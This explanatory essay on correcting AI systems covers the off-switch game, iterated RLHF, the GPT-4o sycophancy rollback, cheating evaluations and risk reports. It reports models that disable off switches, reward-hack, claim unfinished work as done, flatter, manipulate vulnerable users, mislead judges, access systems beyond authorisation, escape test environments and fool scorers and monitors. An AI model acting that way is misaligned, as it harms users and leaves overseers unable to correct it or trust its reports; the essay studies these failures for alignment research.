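A machine that defers to people because it is unsure of its goal can also stop deferring as it becomes more certain. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that such a machine has a better option than obeying people, which is to learn what it can by observing them and then act on the result. The table shows the same effect on a small scale. As the robot's confidence rises from 60% to 99%, the error rate it should tolerate in a judge falls from 40% to 1%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues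 acknowledged that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

Defenders of the approach reply that a machine with a sound prior and plenty of evidence would know what people want by the time it refused to stop, so refusing would serve them. If it was still badly wrong, they say, the mistake must lie in its prior or its model of human behaviour, and uncertainty wouldn't be to blame. Critics answer that people want an off switch in case the prior or the model is wrong. The critics have the stronger argument, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that even unlimited observation can leave a machine confident in the wrong goal. But in practice a machine may take a long time to run out of uncertainty. A household robot keeps meeting new objects and new guests,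 so it can know its owner well and still be unsure about a particular decision.

Disobedience isn't always a fault either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that when people aren't perfectly rational, a machine can serve them better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their literal orders. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine can also have reason to disable its off switch when it and the person each see only part of the situation. Suppose a robot carrying a hot drink takes a detour to avoid a wet floor that its owner can't see. The owner might sensibly stop the detour, even though the robot would serve them better by continuing. Telling the owner about the water would be better still, but the original game gives the robot no way to do so.

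Other researchers have tried to make shutdown acceptable to a system without relying on uncertainty. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes adding a term to the reward so that the system is indifferent to whether people switch it off. In all of these models, the system works out which choice has the highest expected value, but nothing in the design of a language model obviously makes it do that. The off-switch game illustrates a good reason to accept correction, but developers can't assume that a chatbot has one. In practice, they correct a chatbot by changing its training.

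### Repeating the rounds of RLHF

A chatbot trained against a reward model, like the driver on the verge, ends up in situations the training data didn't cover. The reward model learned from the old chatbot's answers, but training pushes the new chatbot towards different ones. *Iterated RLHF* addresses this by repeating the process, with people comparing the latest chatbot's answers before each new round. Developers have used the method for Claude and Llama models, according to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025). It resembles DAgger, except that people only have to say which answer is better, not supply the right one.

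In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether repeating RLHF reduces over-optimisation. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and the chatbot had 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the team collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the chatbot had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance, and the gap between the proxy and true scores had narrowed. Most methods improved little after the third round, and none eliminated over-optimisation.

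The best approach was to pool the comparisons from every round and restart the chatbot from its original version each time. Pooling gives later reward models more data, which would help even if the new answers were no more informative than the old ones. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better than in the first round, so some of the benefit came from judging the chatbot's current answers. Restarting also helped. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's chatbot, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, partly because its answers had become too alike for training to find better ones.

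Repeated rounds of correction can also do harm, because the chatbot's answers determine what the next reward model learns from. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a loop in which a chatbot exploits a reward model's blind spots and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces the errors. In a simulation where the true reward was known, the standard method first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away from it. This was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward.

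Their remedy uses the way a reward model's scores change when it is retrained. In its simplest form, it is

adjusted score = new score + k × (new score − previous score)

where k sets the strength of the adjustment. If an answer scored 5 under the previous reward model and 3 under the new one, the reward model was probably overrating it and may still be. With k = 1, its adjusted score is 3 + (3 − 5) = 1, so the chatbot has less reason to exploit what is left of the error. On 817 questions designed to test truthfulness, an AI judge preferred the answers of a small Llama model trained with a version of this adjustment 242 times and those of the standard model 201 times, with 374 ties. An ideal version that consulted the true preferences won 440 to 256. The practical version therefore captures only a small part of the possible gain.

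A larger experiment from October 2026 shows why fixing known errors isn't enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a mental health counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score kept rising, but the counsellor's score on a separate test peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". When the researchers trained the same model to write stories, almost all of the stories eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

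The researchers used a list of the counsellor's bad habits, with many examples of each, to make about 15,000 new comparisons. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model. A counsellor trained against the new model again got better and then worse, mostly through new tricks. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test comparisons had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so it didn't reveal the remaining problem. The result doesn't show that repeated rounds with fresh human judgements would fail, because the researchers retrained the reward model only once and built the new comparisons automatically instead of asking psychologists about the latest replies.

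Baldo and colleagues had more success with correction during training. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 of the counsellor's replies, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and wrote a penalty for at most one of them. A smaller model then checked every reply and subtracted half a point for each penalty that applied. The counsellor's test score now peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. The model that wrote the penalties also graded this test, but Kimi-K3, a separate grader, also favoured the method. The penalties can only target habits that have already appeared and that another AI model recognises as bad.

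### Learning from users after release

Testing before release can uncover faults to correct, as when Anthropic found that Claude resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios. After release, users make far more varied requests than any test includes, and their reactions provide new feedback. That feedback can also mislead training, as it did with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company quickly reversed.

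OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data scores the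 flattering one 2 points higher. If the thumbs data makes up 25% of the total, the honest answer scores higher by 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it, not that the answer was good for them, and repeated flattery might even change what they like. OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

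Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it was likely to share the weakness of the new reward. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

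By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and users' feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could make these corrections without working out exactly what the training had taught the model, because it still had an older version that behaved better.

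OpenAI also changed how it decides whether to release a model. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It planned to let volunteers try some models early, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between personalities. The promise to act on testers' impressions addresses this failure most directly, because those impressions had been the only warning in April.

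## Where feedback and correction fail

A robot that breaks a vase is fairly easy to correct. Its owner hears the crash and knows that a broken vase is a loss, and nothing the robot does will change their mind. They can show it a safer route, and the damage is small. People who correct chatbots and software agents often lack at least one of these advantages. They may not notice an error, or they may mistake it for good work, sometimes because the system has influenced their judgment. Their correction may hide the fault instead of removing it. A few errors could also do so much damage that nobody gets the chance to repair anything.

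### Errors that nobody notices

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's computer system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic discovered this only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts with help from AI agents and found three similar incidents, but the search missed a batch of transcripts that included this one.

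Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People could not have read so many transcripts, so AI review was probably the only practical way to check. But the result depends on how well Claude recognises misconduct by Claude models.

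Reviewers can also miss errors in work that looks finished. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay from an AI safety organisation, describes giving long projects to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts and then reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, where a gap was difficult to spot. When asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't, but a user who didn't ask would have seen nothing to correct. The essay's author thinks AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself. This is one researcher's experience, on unusually hard tasks and with models that Anthropic has since replaced.

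Hidden cheating misleads the people who measure AI as well as those who use it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have an ability it lacks.

### Judges who approve wrong answers

People can review an AI's wrong answer and still approve it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In their reading task, a small Llama model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In a programming task, students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct,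 and they could write tests and run it. In both tasks, people earned more when they judged correctly.

The researchers trained the reading model with two different rewards. One came from earlier human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they first watched students check programs and found that the students wrote only two or three simple tests each. In training, the researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed a problem's two simplest tests, out of about 34.

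| Task and source of reward | Answers people approved | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were correct only slightly more often than before, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. People in the first row ended up being wrong more than half the time, which is worse than choosing between two answers by coin toss.

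Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The reading model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, while still failing some of the harder tests. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on these models.

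The judges had little time. People with no time limit had supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, so careful readers could still tell right from wrong. The programming reward also encouraged half-finished solutions, though its correlation with students' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between students (0.63). The models were small and are now old. The experiment is therefore good evidence about quick judgements, which are also the cheapest to collect in bulk.

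Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic. Training can turn even a slight preference for agreement into a strong one. Suppose raters choose an answer that goes along with a user's mistake over one that corrects it 55% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and the drift penalty is λ = 0.1, the best policy gives the agreeable answer exp(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4, times as often as the correction, which is a split of about 88 to 12.

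### Training on users' reactions

A user who clicks thumbs-up is rating a conversation they just took part in, whereas a paid rater usually judges someone else's. The system can therefore get a better rating by changing the user as well as by improving its answer. The off-switch game did not include this possibility. The person in it might judge badly, but the robot could not influence their judgement.

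In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

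A hypothetical example shows why training would favour this. Suppose 70% of all users give a thumbs-up to an honest reply, while a manipulative reply gets one from 95% of vulnerable users but only 30% of the others.

| Policy | Overall thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70.0% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 31.3% |
| Manipulative only with the vulnerable 2% | 70.5% |

The targeted policy scores half a point higher and is hard to catch. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will see two manipulative ones on average, and has a 13% chance of seeing none.

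Williams and Carroll tested two possible remedies, continuing safety training alongside training on the user ratings and using another language model to filter out bad answers. These helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

The study used simulated users and settings that clearly rewarded manipulation, so it doesn't show how often real products do this. OpenAI's reversed GPT-4o update is the best-known real case of user ratings apparently contributing to flattery, but there is no evidence that it singled out vulnerable people. Newer models still have the problem. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, gave Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scores of 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for "dark patterns", or manipulative tactics.

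### Preferences that the system can change

A system can influence the preferences it learns from, which is a harder problem than dishonest ratings. After months with a system, a user may sincerely prefer what it provides, and it is then unclear whether the system should satisfy those preferences or the user's earlier ones.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the problem a mathematical form. The paper writes the reward for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′ as

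R_θ(s, a, s′)

where θ (theta) stands for the person's preferences at the time, and the system's actions can change θ. The same event can then be good under one θ and bad under another.

A woman who uses a news app might currently enjoy long articles and find video clips of outraged people tiresome, but a month of watching the clips would give her a taste for them.

| What the app shows each day | Points by her present tastes | Points by her tastes after a month of clips |
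|---|---|---|
| Long articles | 6 | 1 |
| Clips | 2 | 9 |

Suppose a reader currently prefers long articles. An app that goes by her present tastes will keep showing her long articles. An app that aims to satisfy whatever tastes she has at the time should change her tastes, because she will lose some enjoyment for a month but then get 9 points of enjoyment a day instead of 6.

The second rule would exclude opera as well as the clips, because the numbers could be the same for both, yet many people would be glad that someone had talked them into opera. A stricter rule would allow a change only if she approves of the result both before and after, but this excludes opera too, and an assistant that followed it closely could hardly recommend a book. The clips and the opera differ in how she would feel if she understood how her tastes had changed, and the numbers in the table don't record that.

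"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of what it would mean for a system to be aligned with someone whose preferences can change. Each definition may either allow the system to influence that person in undesirable ways or be too cautious to be practical. The paper also shows that existing training methods may systematically reward systems for influencing people in questionable ways. Collecting more ratings won't settle which definition is right, because the system may have shaped the preferences behind those ratings.

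### Help for the judge

*Debate* may help judges catch errors they would otherwise miss. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on passages from the collection Wen and colleagues used. The judges couldn't see the passage, but the debaters could quote from it. People who followed a debate picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help.

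The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but one obvious difference is that Wen and colleagues' judges read only one model's case for its own answer, with no opponent to point out the invented evidence. Debate will probably help less where there is no text to quote. If two systems argued about a plan to reform a health service, both could be persuasive, and the judge would have no passage that settled the matter.

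Developers more often have a second AI system review the work of the first. Redwood Research's essay reports that this gives a reasonable picture in straightforward cases, as long as the reviewer has instructions not to trust the existing write-up. Several things went wrong on harder projects:

- When an AI agent launched its own reviewer, it sometimes wrote instructions that led to a gentler review.
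- Reviewers often missed cheating unless their instructions told them to look for it and described the kind to look for.
- Some write-ups convinced reviewers that the agent had succeeded when it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer was looking for exactly the trick the agent had used.
- Projects with cheating could get better reviews than honest ones, because they achieved less but looked better.

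The last of these is the most serious for training, because developers who used such reviews as a reward would be rewarding the write-up. AI review still catches a lot. In one case, a language model spotted a counsellor chatbot's bad habits during training and penalised them.

Paul Christiano expects monitoring to break down eventually, and writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that even optimists about it typically expect the same. It breaks down when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone has pointed it out, because they can't trust the AI systems that advise them. Nobody knows how capable AI would have to be for this to happen.

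### Repairs that miss the cause

Once people have found an error, they still have to work out what caused it. After Claude's break-ins, Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfigured test, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, according to a list of criticisms quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better.

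Disconnecting the tests from the internet is enough if the misconfiguration was the whole cause. But if Claude was also too willing to continue when the evidence suggested that its targets were real, it may do the same in another situation.

Penalising bad behaviour has a similar weakness. Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 4 points on average, while cheating earns 10 but costs 20 if the developer catches it:

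expected reward from cheating = 10 − 20 × chance of getting caught

If the developer catches cheating 60% of the time, cheating earns −2 on average, so training pushes the system away from it. But a subtler method caught only 20% of the time earns 6, which is more than honesty earns. Doubling the penalty would cut that to 2, but a method caught only 5% of the time would still earn 8.

Christiano thinks there is a real danger that training tasks that penalise bad behaviour will produce a model that still seeks reward and tries harder not to get caught. He thinks recent evidence has made this look more likely. A powerful model of this kind might eventually escape human control so that it could cheat without being penalised. If developers then regained control and retrained it, the next version would have a reason to stop them from noticing if it did the same.

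Good test results may not mean that a model has learned the intended values. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies report scores on various alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether the models have simply learned in training to game them. Developers can cause this unintentionally by training models on near-copies of a test. Models may also behave differently when they believe they are in training, so good results after a correction can make it look more effective than it was.

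One way to find the cause would be to understand how the network works. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano returned to run in 2026, is trying to explain a trained network's behaviour well enough to predict when it will go wrong in new situations. For example, if a model answered truthfully only when it classified its situation as training, a good explanation would reveal that before anyone observed a deceptive answer. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete.

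### When there may be no second try

All of these problems are easier to manage if developers can keep trying, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that we shouldn't count on this. In most fields, engineers build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth reasoned that if this cycle works for AI, people will probably cope. He concluded that the worst outcomes are concentrated in cases where the cycle fails, and that safety research should focus on those cases.

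The cycle could fail suddenly, if a system becomes powerful so quickly that no one can correct its first serious error. It could also fail slowly. Wentworth worried that training on human approval removes only the problems people can see, so a system may look better with each round while its hidden faults remain. Wen and colleagues later found something close to this on a small scale. Wentworth was arguing about where to direct effort, though, and didn't establish how likely the cycle is to fail.

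Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued the opposite in 2023, that AI systems should be easier to control than people. Unlike parents or employers, developers can inspect and change every number in a network, run the same model through thousands of situations, and go back to an earlier copy if they don't like the result. Training also adjusts the whole network towards the behaviour that developers want, whereas people can only reward or punish each other from outside.

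Much of this is true, and OpenAI relied on an earlier copy when it withdrew its sycophantic update. But developers can read every number in a network without knowing what the numbers do, so they can make a very precise change and still be unsure what else they have changed.

Driverless taxis improved in steps. Waymo spent more than a decade on its cars before opening a fully driverless service. It began with safety drivers in a sunny Phoenix suburb that had new roads laid out on a grid. Driving there provided data that simulators couldn't, which the company used to train better models. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, reports that by June 2026 the cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than people had on the same roads.

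Waymo's cars meet the conditions for correction unusually well. Crashes are easy to detect, people agree that they are failures, and the car can't persuade its passengers otherwise. A crash may be a tragedy for the people involved, but engineers can still fix the fleet afterward. Skorburg points out that companies have taken nearly the opposite approach with AI agents, releasing them with a huge range of abilities and much less reliability.

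Both sides can cite an incident from July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. The damage was evidently recoverable, and Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down their reinforcement learning to improve safety after that summer's incidents. This is how gradual improvement should work, with a limited failure coming before a catastrophic one.

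Christiano is more pessimistic, and thinks a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face for reward could be doing much the same thing as a more capable model that would try to take over a government. Failures like the one in July therefore give a warning, but Christiano doubts they will lead to a new solution.

Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%, which is one expert's guess. The methods would break down, in his sense, if developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. That hasn't happened yet, even though models already do many things that nobody wanted. His estimate leaves a 70–80% chance that the methods could work in principle, and he thinks developers could push them much further than they have. They could still fail if companies apply them carelessly.

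### What correction had achieved by late 2026

By December 2026, the best models rarely cheated on at least one independent test. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. In one scenario described by Faisal, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

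| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that developers can reduce cheating considerably from one version to the next. So does the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 models, though the Gemini models may differ in size and purpose as well as training. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train on them and the low scores are more convincing. It says it pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

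The exact ranking is less reliable than the overall spread. For instance, the error range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. We also can't tell from the test why the scores differ, or how much of the improvement came from correcting earlier failures. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 80 cases of cheating in 10,000 similar tasks.

A test like this can only count cheating that its scorers recognise. In the Redwood essay, the author gave a 70% chance that the overselling and cheating seen in Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on work that is hard to check, such as questions on which experts disagree. Gray Swan's results are consistent with the predicted reduction, but they don't test whether the behaviour persists on hard-to-check work.

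Over the same year, Anthropic's rating of the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe rose from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. The commentary compares Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, with the company's previous report.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the faults it knows about would do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. It considers reversible and irreversible threats separately. If such a severe fault did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

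In October the evaluation group METR published an outside assessment of this case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

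They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

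The findings of Jurkovic and colleagues are compatible with Gray Swan's because the two groups measured different things. A model can cheat less often than its predecessors while its developer still has no good way to rule out a rare and serious fault. If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, that reason weakens as models become more capable, and developers will have to rely more on the monitoring and training that METR found less convincing.
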